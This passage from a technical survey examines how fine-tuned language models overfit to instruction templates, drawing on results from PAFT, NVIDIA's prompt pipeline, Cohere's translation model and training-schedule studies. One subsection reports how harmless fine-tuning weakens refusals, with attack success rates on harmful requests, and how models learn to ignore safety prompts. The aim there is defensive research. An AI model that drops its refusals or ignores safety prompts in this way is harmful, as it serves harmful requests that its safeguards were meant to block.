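On the larger Qwen3-8B, the choice of a single template made a bigger difference. Training on the first template alone gave an average score of 0.585 and training on the third gave 0.501, compared with 0.599 for training on several. Sadrieh advises caution about this model because he did not train its output layer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores for the three single templates were within 0.007 of one another, and training on several templates scored 0.020 higher than training on the first.

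### The same models under forced choice

All of these results from Sadrieh use Rouge-L. When he scored the same models by forced choice, the extra templates did little to make them steadier. The table compares training on the first template with training on 5.3 templates.

| Model | Best-to-worst gap, Rouge-L | Best-to-worst gap, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.362 to 0.314 | 0.142 to 0.165 |
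| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.236 to 0.220 | 0.194 to 0.192 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.255 to 0.196 | 0.103 to 0.113 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.277 to 0.283 | 0.073 to 0.070 |

Under Rouge-L, the gap narrowed on three of the four models. Under forced choice, it widened on the two small models and hardly changed on the two larger ones. The scoring view roughly predicts this pattern. All templates for a dataset in the 5.3 setting have the same expected answers, so the narrower gaps under Rouge-L do not depend on learning new answer formats.

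Forced choice may also have been too coarse to detect an improvement, particularly on the Qwen models, whose scores were not far above guessing. But Sanh and colleagues used forced choice throughout and still found a narrower spread on most datasets. Their model was larger and they measured spread by the interquartile range, so the results are not directly comparable.

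## Whether fine-tuning on a single instruction narrows a model

Developers who fine-tune a model for one job often use a single instruction for every training example. If models overfit to templates, the effect should be easiest to find in this case. Researchers have looked for it with two measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions. The more common one compares the spread of scores across equivalent wordings before and after tuning. The other is the score on the training wording minus the average score on the other wordings.

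Suppose a model scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40 on three wordings of an instruction, A, B and C, before tuning, and 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 after tuning on A alone. The standard deviation has halved from 0.10 to 0.05, so the model's scores vary less across wordings. But A's lead over the average of B and C has grown from zero to 0.075, as we would expect from template overfitting.

### The spread across wordings

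For the passage-ranking experiment, Choi fine-tuned models on 10,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a large search dataset, with one fixed instruction per run. Instruction A asks whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B adds a long definition that rules out passages that only touch on the topic. The models then ranked 100 candidate passages per query by how much more probable they made "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". Choi repeated this with each of the ten unseen instructions. The table gives the standard deviation of the ranking score across these ten instructions, averaged over three runs.

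| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on A | Tuned on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Choi estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the results on 10,000 random resamples of the test queries. These are the changes for the Qwen3 models:

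| Model | Change after tuning on A (95% interval) | Change after tuning on B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | −0.0640 (−0.0846 to −0.0418) | −0.0607 (−0.0781 to −0.0407) |
| 4 billion | −0.0189 (−0.0339 to −0.0072) | −0.0180 (−0.0322 to −0.0051) |
| 8 billion | −0.0039 (−0.0151 to +0.0032) | +0.0063 (−0.0073 to +0.0166) |

The two smaller models clearly became less sensitive. Neither training instruction changed the 8-billion-parameter model's sensitivity by an amount distinguishable from zero, but its sensitivity was 0.0103 higher after tuning on B than after tuning on A (interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and the direction was the same in all three runs. A third training instruction, less detailed than B, gave nearly the same difference from A, 0.0106 (0.0025 to 0.0173).

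This pattern did not clearly appear in other models of similar size. Gemma's sensitivity was also higher after B than after A in every run, but the difference was only 0.0024, and its interval includes zero (−0.0013 to 0.0086). For Mistral, the difference was −0.0009 (−0.0044 to 0.0027).

A single test instruction accounts for the rise in standard deviation for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Without it, the standard deviation of the averaged scores is 0.0130 before tuning and 0.0131 after. The instruction is the shortest of the ten, little more than "Does the passage answer the query?" After tuning on B, its score fell from 0.7019 to 0.6900, while the average over all ten rose from 0.7096 to 0.7293. Tuning on A, which also refers to answering the query, raised its score to 0.7268. Tuning on B, a long definition, thus lowered the score for the instruction least like it, which is consistent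 with template overfitting. However, this score varied more across the three runs than any other for that model.

Most of the smallest model's improvement came on instructions that had worked poorly. After tuning on A, its score with the worst instruction rose by 0.28, while its score with the best rose by only 0.07. The answer-format view also predicts this, because a model that has learned to answer with the two labels depends less on each instruction to explain the task.

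Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, found a narrower spread on a very different task. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to produce random numbers from a stated probability distribution. All the training prompts followed one template. They then tested four versions of the prompt on types of distribution left out of training: the original, one that gave the distribution's parameters in JSON, one that began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, and one phrased as a polite question. They measured error as the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the correct ones.

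Baldelli and colleagues tuned each model in two ways, and the gap between the best and worst versions shrank for all 24 tuned models. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 1.533 to 0.032 with one method and 0.020 with the other. The worst version after tuning had a lower error than the best version before tuning.

The raw gaps between wordings can be misleading because tuning also greatly reduced the error. In one of the two tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, the gap fell from 1.758 to 0.567, while the average error fell from 9.27 to 0.75. This model became much better under every wording, but the choice of wording came to matter more in relative terms. The gap rose from 19% of the average error to 75%.

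Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, report that differences between three prompt formats vanished after they tuned small GPT-2 models on one of them. This is weaker evidence, partly because the untuned models performed close to chance when judging whether film reviews were favourable, even with worked examples. Raja and Vats also describe the tuned models as classifiers. If these models chose between two classes without generating text, it no longer mattered whether the prompt called a review "good" or "positive". Experiments with PAFT, a method that trains on many prompts, also found a smaller spread after tuning on a single prompt, 4.78 compared with 8.38 for untuned models.

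Broad instruction tuning can increase a model's sensitivity to prompt wording. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive whichever dataset it was tuned on. Conventional tuning gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Putting less weight on response tokens during training consistently reduced sensitivity.

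The studies may disagree because they started with different kinds of models. Choi and Baldelli and colleagues took models that already followed instructions and trained them on one narrow task. The 2025 study started with base models and measured sensitivity with the POSIX index, which covers spelling errors and layout changes as well as rewording. A first round of instruction tuning could increase sensitivity, and later training on a single task could reduce it for that task.

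### The lead of the training wording

Choi excludes the training instructions from the passage-ranking test but includes them in the product-search experiment. Choi does not report the leads below, which are calculated from the published accuracies under free generation.

Before tuning, the model scored 64.83% with instruction 1 and an average of 65.70% with the other nine, so instruction 1 trailed by 0.87 points. After tuning on instruction 1, the scores were 70.28% and 66.84%, a lead of 3.44 points. The training wording gained 5.4 points and the others gained 1.1 on average. The same calculation for instruction 10, and for each instruction in the model tuned on the other one, gives these leads in percentage points:

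| Test instruction | Before tuning | Tuned on the other instruction | Tuned on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | −0.9 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| Instruction 10 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In the middle column, Instruction 1 has moved from 0.9 points behind to 1.9 ahead, even though that model never trained on it. Most of its 4.3-point gain therefore came from learning the task, perhaps because this wording suits a model that has already learned it. Only about 1.5 points came from training on the wording itself, which is close to the advantage found by comparing the two tuned models directly.

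An effect of this size is hard to separate from chance on a test set of probably 600 pairs. If two tuned models differed in correctness on a tenth of the pairs (the real rate is unknown), the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 1.3 points. Both instructions show the effect, and the leads also grew under forced choice, from −1.1 to 2.4 points and from 1.6 to 2.7, which favours a real effect. But all these figures come from the same test pairs, so they are not independent confirmations.

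The two measures also give conflicting results for the model tuned on instruction 1, because its scores varied less across the other nine wordings after tuning.

Baldelli and colleagues' results show little sign that tuned models do better with the original template. If it had no advantage, it would have the lowest error of the four versions in about six of the 24 tuned models, and it did in five. It had the lowest error in one of the 12 untuned models, so training may have improved its relative performance slightly. The test is mild, however, because the version with the weather sentence still contains the whole training prompt, and the JSON version keeps most of its words.

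The lead is much larger when templates differ in layout as well as wording. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each with one of five templates, and tested every copy with all five. Two templates are plain text, one minimal and one with the fixed wording developed for Alpaca. The other three put the request inside Llama's markers for a user's turn in a chat. One of these adds nothing else, one adds the Alpaca wording, and one adds a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful but safe. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

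| Training template | Tested with plain text | Alpaca | Chat | Chat with Alpaca | Chat with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 20.6 | 6.5 |
| Plain text | **33.0** | 27.0 | 31.9 | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Alpaca | 6.1 | **34.0** | 21.3 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Chat | 25.1 | 20.8 | **33.4** | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Chat with Alpaca | 7.5 | 32.5 | 15.6 | **33.1** | 21.8 |
| Chat with safety prompt | 20.9 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 31.0 | **33.5** |

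Each tuned model scored highest with the template it was trained on, and each template's highest score came from the model trained on it. Models averaged 33.4% with their training template and 24.2% with the others. General differences in template quality cancel out in this comparison. In three of the 20 mismatched cases, the model scored lower than it had before tuning. With the plain template, the model tuned on Alpaca's wording solved 6.1% of the problems, compared with 15.3% for the untuned model.

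Similarity to the training template seems to matter more than an exact match. The model tuned on Alpaca's wording did almost as well when chat markers surrounded that wording, but poorly without it. The effect of tuning on the spread of scores depended on the training template, as it did for Choi's largest Qwen3 model. The standard deviation across the five templates was 6.4 points before tuning. It fell to between 3.8 and 4.9 after tuning on the three templates without Alpaca's wording, and rose to about 11 after tuning on the two with it.

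These templates differ far more than two paraphrases do, since some lack the chat markers the model depends on. Part of the loss could also come from answers whose format doesn't satisfy the exact-match rule. In the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with only the three chat templates and one pass through the data, the matching template led by about 1.8 points on average. The model tuned on Alpaca's wording scored higher with the safety prompt (63.0%) than with its own template (60.9%).

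### A steady model may be ignoring the instruction

If a model's output did not depend on its instruction, it would score the same under every paraphrase, so the spread of its scores would be zero and the training wording would have no advantage over the others. Both measures would therefore miss an extreme form of narrowing, in which the model does the trained task regardless of the instruction.

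Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found this kind of failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each of the 3,981 training examples paired a position with the correct next move. Every training prompt used the names up, down, left and right for the moves. The test prompts defined new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, but the puzzles were no harder.

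| Model and training prompts | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Numbers requested, original names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Llama, fixed names | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

The results in the last column show why the models scored zero. In that test, Lin and colleagues asked for numbers, but the game accepted only the original words. The models trained on fixed names solved at least 90% of the puzzles, so they could still play but kept using the old names. Early in training, they had mostly used the new names correctly, so they lost this ability through tuning rather than because of a weakness in the original models.

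Lin and colleagues call this the frozen-prompt hypothesis. The position changes between training examples but the instruction stays the same, so the instruction carries no information about which answer is correct, and the model can reach a low training error without using it. To make the instruction informative, Lin and colleagues replaced the four names with random words in each training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant, so the model had to use the instruction to answer correctly. This lowered Qwen's score on the original names by seven points.

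The hypothesis fits the results less well in their other task, a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training but as 5 in one of the tests. Llama's success rate fell from 0.71 to zero in that test, but was 0.68 when the game kept the old values despite the new instruction. Qwen's fell from 0.61 to 0.23, but was only 0.01 under the old values, so continuing to use them does not explain its failures. Training on written-out reasoning instead of bare answers also helped, even when the prompts did not vary. It raised Qwen's success rate in Sokoban from zero to 0.80 with numbered moves, but only to 0.22 with mixed symbols.

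Longer training can worsen or improve generalization. When Lin and colleagues trained models on bare answers, longer training destroyed the ability to follow new instructions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that models trained on long written reasoning first got worse at tasks outside the training data, then recovered and overtook the original model. A short run can therefore make training on bare answers look safer than it is, and training on long reasoning look too narrow.

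The changed instructions in Sokoban ask for different answers, so they are not paraphrases. The result is therefore not template overfitting, which is defined for prompts with the same meaning, and a model with this fault would pass any test based on rewording. But the result raises doubt about the narrower spreads that Choi found. The models may have learned to recognise the same request in many forms, or they may have relied less on the request. One could test this by swapping the two labels in the instruction, so that "Relevant" marks a passage that does not answer the query, and checking whether the tuned model complies. Choi's models still responded somewhat to wording, since their scores varied across the paraphrases.

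### Effects on other tasks

A tuned model can also look unharmed because developers test it only on the trained task. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task and then on a second, using either the second task's original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases of similar length. This gave 21 versions of each model, trained identically except for that wording. They tested every version on the second task with the prompt used to train it, on the first task, and on a task not used in training.

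The versions were almost equal on the second task but differed widely on the other two. In the most extreme case reported, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise Amazon reviews as the second task. Compared with training on the original instruction, training with "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review" lowered the model's score by 65% on the earlier task and 55% on the unseen one. Training with a slightly clumsier paraphrase raised the scores by 91% and 52%. These are relative changes, so a small difference can look large when the original score is low.

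Wordings that preserved performance on the earlier task also tended to help on unseen tasks. Shi and colleagues found that the best predictor of a wording's effect was the model's loss on the training data before the second round. This loss is higher when the model, given that instruction, assigns lower probability to the correct answers. Choosing the paraphrase with the lowest loss raised the final average score in all 48 of their comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.9 points. Choosing the paraphrase with the highest loss lowered it in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

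Shi and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction makes the model store more of the task in its parameters, and that these changes interfere with other abilities. A clear instruction supplies much of what the model needs, so the parameters change less. If so, the wording of a single training instruction would matter even if the model later handled every paraphrase equally well. The experiment does not test that last point, because each version of the model was given the second task only in the wording it had trained on.

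### Changing the template to preserve refusals

What a model learns under one template does not always carry over to another, and developers can sometimes benefit from this. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. To counter this, Lyu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one only when the model is in use, contrary to the usual advice to keep the same template for both.

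They tested the idea with 400 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful if GPT-4 gave the response the highest of five harm ratings. With the safety prompt in place, no attack succeeded on the untuned Llama model. After tuning on mathematics problems with the same safety prompt, 18.1% succeeded. When they tuned with the bare chat template and added the safety prompt only for the test, 1.1% succeeded, but mathematics accuracy was 30.0% instead of 33.5%. The same change lowered the attack success rate from 27.0% to 4.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 21.5% to 2.5% for Llama tuned on OpenOrca, a much broader dataset.

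Testing with a different template from the one used in tuning was not enough in itself to keep models safe. After tuning on the bare chat template, 11.0% of attacks succeeded under that template and 20.5% succeeded when the test added Alpaca's wording. Models tuned with one safety prompt also remained noticeably less safe when Lyu and colleagues tested them with a different one. This last result is evidence against the loss of safety being tied to the prompt's exact words. The models may instead have learned to ignore safety prompts in general, because the prompts never affected the answers to the mathematics problems, much as the Sokoban models learned to ignore the names of the moves.

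*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples is still enough to disrupt refusals substantially. In one setting, avoiding the training examples that conflicted most with safety lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. That result concerns the choice of examples, so it does not show whether changing the template would protect newer models as well as it protected Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

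## Training on paraphrased instructions

Paraphrase augmentation trains a model on many rewordings of each instruction to make it less dependent on any one wording. This has become easy because a language model can write hundreds of variants. NVIDIA and Cohere both use the method. In published tests, it makes models perform much more consistently on new wordings of the tasks they were trained on. On unfamiliar tasks with human-written templates, the benefit is smaller, and performance still differs widely between the best and worst templates.

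### How paraphrase augmentation works

A developer writes a few seed instructions by hand, such as "Does the passage answer the question? Reply Yes or No." The developer then asks a language model to reword them and removes variants that change the task or no longer fit the stored answers.

| Generated variant | Keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the passage answers the question. Respond with Yes or No. | Yes | The task and the answers are the same |
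| Is the passage about the topic of the question? Reply Yes or No. | No | A passage can be on topic without answering the question |
| Does the passage fail to answer the question? Reply Yes or No. | No | The correct answers are reversed |
| Tell me whether the passage answers the question. | Doubtful | A full sentence would now be a reasonable reply |

The developer can mix the surviving variants into the training data in two ways. One is to give each example a single variant chosen at random, which leaves the amount of training unchanged. The other is to repeat each example with every variant, which lengthens training.

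The last step is to test the model on wordings kept out of training. Held-out variants from the same generator test new wordings in a familiar style. Instructions written by people who have never seen the seed instructions are a harder test, and instructions for an unfamiliar task are harder still.

### PAFT

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, tested the method on one task at a time. (This Wei is not the lead author of the FLAN study.) They first fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B in the ordinary way using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the model with more than 450 prompts. Typically, fewer than 10% of the prompts came close to the best accuracy. In one case, two prompts that differed by a single word scored 86.27% and 66.93%.

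Wei and colleagues had ten language models write prompts for each task to make the training set more varied. The models received human-written examples to imitate for half of the prompts and no examples for the rest. The prompts written without examples were more varied, but some were weaker. The researchers kept the weaker ones because real users write weak prompts too. They then randomly split the prompts into 400 for training and 50 for testing.

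Training proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each pass through the data, draw a prompt *p* at random from the 400.
2. Combine *p* with the next training example (*x*, *y*) and update the model's parameters: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*, *p*), where ℓ is the usual training loss and η the step size.
3. Keep the same prompt for K steps, then draw a new one.
4. At the end of the data, start the next pass from the current parameters.

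The default is K = 4 with three passes. Each example appears once per pass, so it appears with at most three of the 400 prompts, and training takes no more steps than it would with a single prompt.

The table gives results on the 50 test prompts, averaged over five test sets: HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and two parts of RACE (reading comprehension). The last column gives the share of test prompts whose accuracy reached a threshold of 90% for HellaSwag, 80% for Winogrande and 85% for the others.

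| Training prompts | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Prompts with high accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.24 | 8.38 | 0% |
| One, written by a person | 81.86 | 4.78 | 5% |
| One, with the highest accuracy on the training set | 80.25 | 3.63 | 32% |
| One, chosen for robustness by BATprompt | 81.56 | 3.51 | 34% |
| One, chosen for accuracy by ZOPO | 83.32 | 3.61 | 40% |
| 400 (PAFT) | 87.57 | 1.57 | 94% |

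Training on many prompts lowered the standard deviation by more than three points, while choosing the single prompt more carefully lowered it by about one. Most of the larger reduction came from the first ten or so prompts.

The five standard deviations that Wei and colleagues list for PAFT average 1.22, which does not match the figure of 1.57. Those five also come from runs in which K varied by dataset. With the default K = 4 for every dataset, the mean accuracy is 87.46 and the standard deviation is 1.34. The exact figure matters little, because the standard deviation stayed between 1.34 and 1.91 in all five settings they tried.

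A more serious limitation is that the test prompts come from the same ten models as the training prompts. With 400 training prompts per task, some test prompts may nearly copy a training prompt. Wei and colleagues write in their introduction that PAFT performs robustly across human-written prompts, but the 50 test prompts are machine-written. The 319 instructions that Sun and colleagues collected from students would test that claim better. Wei and colleagues also tested each model only on the task it was trained for.

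The results do not show whether the model became better at understanding new wordings or only at answering in the expected form. The untuned model averaged 45.15% on Winogrande, where guessing between the two options would score 50%. Many of its answers were probably unusable, so some of its variation across prompts must reflect formatting. The running times suggest that formatting also mattered after tuning. Testing averaged 1.02 hours for PAFT and 4.75 hours for the model tuned on one human-written prompt. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to PAFT's shorter outputs, which they take as a sign that the model understands the task. But multiple-choice answers should be short anyway, so long outputs suggest that the model tuned on one prompt often failed to keep to the short form when the wording changed. The times are only a rough guide, since the experiments ran on four kinds of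 graphics processor. Rescoring the saved answers with a judge would show how many of the extra correct answers reflect better decisions.

### NVIDIA's pipeline

PAFT needs a new set of prompts for every task, whereas NVIDIA's method produces a pool of prompts that fits any multiple-choice question and can be added to existing training data. Nathawani divides a prompt into a preamble ("Answer the following multiple choice question"), the problem itself, and a format instruction that specifies how the model should give its answer. The method varies the preamble and the format instruction but keeps the problem unchanged.

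It starts from ten format instructions and five preambles, all written by hand, and combines them into 50 seed rows. Each format instruction comes with a search pattern for finding the answer in the model's output. For example, one instruction asks for the chosen letter inside double brackets, and its pattern looks for a single letter in that position.

For each new prompt, the pipeline picks a seed row and one value on each of six axes:

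| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Sentence type | Imperative, interrogative, declarative |
| Tone | Formal, neutral, concise, encouraging, strict |
| Strictness | Low, medium, high |
| Length | Concise, standard, detailed |
| Subject area | General, science and technology, humanities |
| Order of the parts | Eight arrangements of preamble, format instruction and problem |

These make 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 3,240 combinations, or 162,000 when multiplied by the number of seed rows. A typical run produces only 1,000 prompts, less than 1% of the 162,000, but each value still appears often. Even the eight arrangements occur about 125 times each.

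A language model then writes a preamble in the chosen style, rewords the format instruction and assembles the prompt. Four automatic judges check the result. Three give yes-or-no verdicts on whether the instruction enforces the format, whether it agrees with the search pattern, and whether the whole prompt reads coherently. The fourth rates the preamble from 0 to 3 for tone, length and clarity. The pipeline keeps prompts that pass all three yes-or-no checks and score at least 2 on the rating. Between 15% and 20% of prompts fail at least one yes-or-no check.

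In the published code, the same Qwen3 model writes and judges the prompts. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), the report on the software behind the pipeline, recommends using a different model as judge where possible, because a model may overlook flaws in its own output.

The judges also do not check directly whether a preamble preserves the task. Generic preambles are unlikely to change it, but they can. Nathawani's example of an eight-point spread in accuracy includes the phrasing "Which of the following is true?", which does not suit a question that asks which option is false. Some of that spread could therefore come from preambles that did not fit the question.

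The final step adds the prompts to the existing data. A quarter of the multiple-choice examples receive a standard, or canonical, prompt, and the rest receive a random prompt from the pool. A simple filter checks for lettered options so that, for instance, a programming exercise does not get an instruction to choose a letter. According to Nathawani, too many canonical prompts make the model brittle, while too few weaken its performance on the most important format. NVIDIA settled on 25% after internal tests.

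This mix still strongly favours the canonical wording. In a set of one million multiple-choice examples, the canonical prompt would appear 250,000 times and each of 1,000 variants about 750 times. If familiarity with a wording helps, the model should still perform best on the canonical prompt, which may be what the developers want.

Nathawani does not describe changing the stored answers to match the new format instructions. Suppose an instruction asks for the letter in double brackets but the stored answer still has it in a box. Training on that example would teach the model to ignore the instruction, much as the Sokoban models learned to ignore new names for the moves. The search patterns would make such mismatches easy to find.

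NVIDIA used this recipe in training Nemotron 3 Nano. Greco and colleagues report that variation due to prompt wording fell by roughly half across four benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), competition mathematics and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They do not give before-and-after figures or say how they measured variation. They also do not compare the model with one trained on the same data without the varied prompts, so other changes in training could have contributed. Competition mathematics and programming are not multiple-choice tasks, so either NVIDIA made similar pools for them or the benefit carried over from multiple-choice questions. Nathawani notes that the pipeline can be adapted to both subjects.

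### Cohere's translation model

Translation models can easily overfit to a template, because developers can phrase almost every training example as the same short request. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe a Cohere model that translates between 50 languages. They found that a fixed request like "Translate this to [Language]" led to overfitting to that phrasing.

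To address this, they varied the wording, language and layout of the requests. They wrote a set of paraphrases by hand, expanded it automatically to thousands, and translated every variant into all the supported languages. Each training example then received a random instruction in English, the source language or the target language. The layout changes included joining sentences onto one line, changing the separators between paragraphs, and putting the text inside tags.

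Paraphrased instructions are not always interchangeable. Kocmi and colleagues randomised both the instruction and the glossary's layout in examples that come with a glossary. In half of the documents, they also added glossary entries for words that do not occur in the text, so that the model would not learn to copy every entry. They drew the instructions for these documents from a separate set, which warns that some entries may be irrelevant, because an ordinary instruction to use the glossary would have been misleading.

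Kocmi and colleagues do not compare how the model performs with fixed and varied instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown. The model's strong translation scores do not isolate this effect, because its training also included difficult source texts, preference data and reinforcement learning.

### How to arrange the wordings in training

A model usually learns from a batch of examples at a time, averaging their errors into one update. A developer with several wordings for each example must therefore decide which of them to put together. Take a batch with room for 12 items and a dataset with four templates:

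| Schedule | Contents of one batch |
|---|---|
| One template per batch | 12 different examples, all under the same template |
| All shuffled | A random mix of examples and templates |
| All templates together | 3 different examples, each under all four templates |

PAFT's schedule is close to one template per batch, but Wei and colleagues did not try the alternatives. Sadrieh compared all three in his master's thesis, submitted in July 2026, and Sadrieh and Štefánik did so again in a later paper. Both works use the PromptSource templates and test the models on held-out tasks. These are the Rouge-L scores:

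| Model | Schedule | Paper: mean | Paper: worst template | Thesis: mean | Thesis: worst template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | One per batch | 0.534 | 0.363 | 0.540 | 0.369 |
| | Shuffled | 0.531 | 0.310 | 0.522 | 0.309 |
| | Together | 0.524 | 0.379 | 0.504 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One per batch | 0.645 | 0.493 | 0.649 | 0.528 |
| | Shuffled | 0.642 | 0.458 | 0.658 | 0.523 |
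| | Together | 0.648 | 0.464 | 0.640 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One per batch | 0.563 | 0.449 | 0.539 | 0.416 |
| | Shuffled | 0.554 | 0.406 | 0.548 | 0.441 |
| | Together | 0.556 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | One per batch | 0.653 | 0.462 | 0.580 | 0.416 |
| | Shuffled | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.599 | 0.434 |
| | Together | 0.655 | 0.467 | 0.561 | 0.394 |

Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that one template per batch gives the most reliable gains on the worst template. In the thesis, Sadrieh recommends shuffling and advises against the one-template schedule used in earlier work. Shuffling gave the highest mean of the three schedules on three of the four models.

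The paper and the thesis emphasize different measures, and their experiments also differ. The paper's models trained on every template that passed the manual check, in all 48 datasets. The thesis's models trained only on same-answer templates, in 38 datasets, and were tested on three fewer templates.

Chance differences between training runs may matter more than any of this. The paper includes an extra shuffled run on the restricted templates, with nominally the same recipe as the shuffled run in the thesis. The two runs should score about the same. For the smaller Qwen model they do (0.549 and 0.548), but for the larger one the means are 0.663 and 0.599. The three missing test templates could account for a difference of at most about 0.03. The largest difference between shuffling and one template per batch in either work is only 0.019, so without repeated runs the results cannot show which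 of these two schedules is better.

The evidence against putting all templates together is a little stronger, though not entirely consistent. Sadrieh and Štefánik write that this schedule narrows the gap between the best and worst template scores more by lowering the best than by raising the worst. Yet in their results, its worst-template score is higher than with one template per batch on three of the four models. In the thesis, it is lower on three of the four. Under forced choice, it has the lowest mean score of the three schedules on every model, though the difference is tiny on the larger Qwen model. The paper and the thesis report identical forced-choice scores, so these count as one result. Both works suggest that an example's templates pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions when they share an update.

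### Extra wordings or extra training

To separate the effect of variety from that of longer training, Sadrieh and Štefánik also trained the two small models on a single template for five passes instead of one, which roughly matches the number of steps in multi-template training.

| Training | Llama: mean | Llama: worst template | Qwen: mean | Qwen: worst template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, one pass | 0.479 | 0.210 | 0.514 | 0.308 |
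| One template, five passes | 0.494 | 0.242 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.531 | 0.310 | 0.554 | 0.406 |

Longer training on one template produced 29% of the improvement in the mean for Llama and 12% for Qwen. It also produced about a third of the improvement on the worst template for Llama and nearly half for Qwen. The rest appears to come from the variety of templates, though the same doubt about chance differences between runs applies.

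The paper also allows a rough test of whether varied answer formats help. Compared with the shuffled runs on same-answer templates, the runs on all templates added other answer formats and ten more datasets. The mean score rose by no more than 0.008 on any model, and the worst-template score fell on three of the four. The small Llama model's worst-template score was nearly the same in both sets of runs (0.311 and 0.310), whereas the thesis had found a large rise. These results give little support to the answer-format view, under which new formats should help.

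Worked examples in the prompt are an alternative to training. Sadrieh and Štefánik gave the untuned models four solved examples of the test task, written in the same template as the question. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, this raised the mean score from 0.434 to 0.660 and the worst-template score from 0.191 to 0.469, close to the 0.668 and 0.485 it reached with shuffled training. The other three models did clearly worse with examples than with training. Examples also make every prompt longer and require the developer to have solved cases of the task.

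### The gap that remains

The choice of template still matters a great deal after this training. Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates remains at 40% to 57% of average performance, depending on the training method, when averaged over the four models. The thesis gives a range across models instead, from 34% for the larger Llama to 57% for the smaller one.

Single-template tuning has the largest gap in the paper. Calculated from the published scores, the gap is about 56% of the mean, compared with 40% to 47% for the methods that train on several templates. Varied templates therefore remove about a fifth of the gap, or slightly more.

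The next table uses results from the thesis to show where the gap is widest. It gives the best-to-worst gap as a share of the mean for the models trained on shuffled templates. The middle column covers only test templates with the same expected answers.

| Model | Trained tasks, seen templates | Held-out tasks, same-answer templates | Held-out tasks, all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 9% | 24% | 60% |
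| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8% | 10% | 33% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 29% | 20% | 47% |

On tasks and templates from training, the gap is 10% or less for three of the four models. On held-out tasks, it depends heavily on whether the answer format varies. Comparing only templates with the same expected answers cuts the gap by more than half for every model. Some of that reduction comes from comparing fewer templates. On ANLI, where the number drops from fifteen to eight, this alone would shrink the expected range by about 18% if scores were normally distributed, far less than the observed reduction.

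Much of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from templates that expect different answers, and only part from rewording alone. This fits the answer-format view better than the results from adding formats to the training data did. The scoring view offers another explanation, because Rouge-L can give an incorrect full sentence partial credit for the words it shares with the reference but gives an incorrect "yes" none.

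## Consistency and contrastive losses

Training on paraphrases exposes a model to more wordings but does not directly penalise it for responding to them differently. A consistency loss adds that penalty by comparing the model's output probabilities under equivalent instructions. A contrastive loss works on the model's internal representations instead. Both kinds of loss improved robustness in their original tests. In a later comparison on unfamiliar tasks, two well-known methods mostly did no better than plain training on several templates.

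### Why penalise disagreement directly
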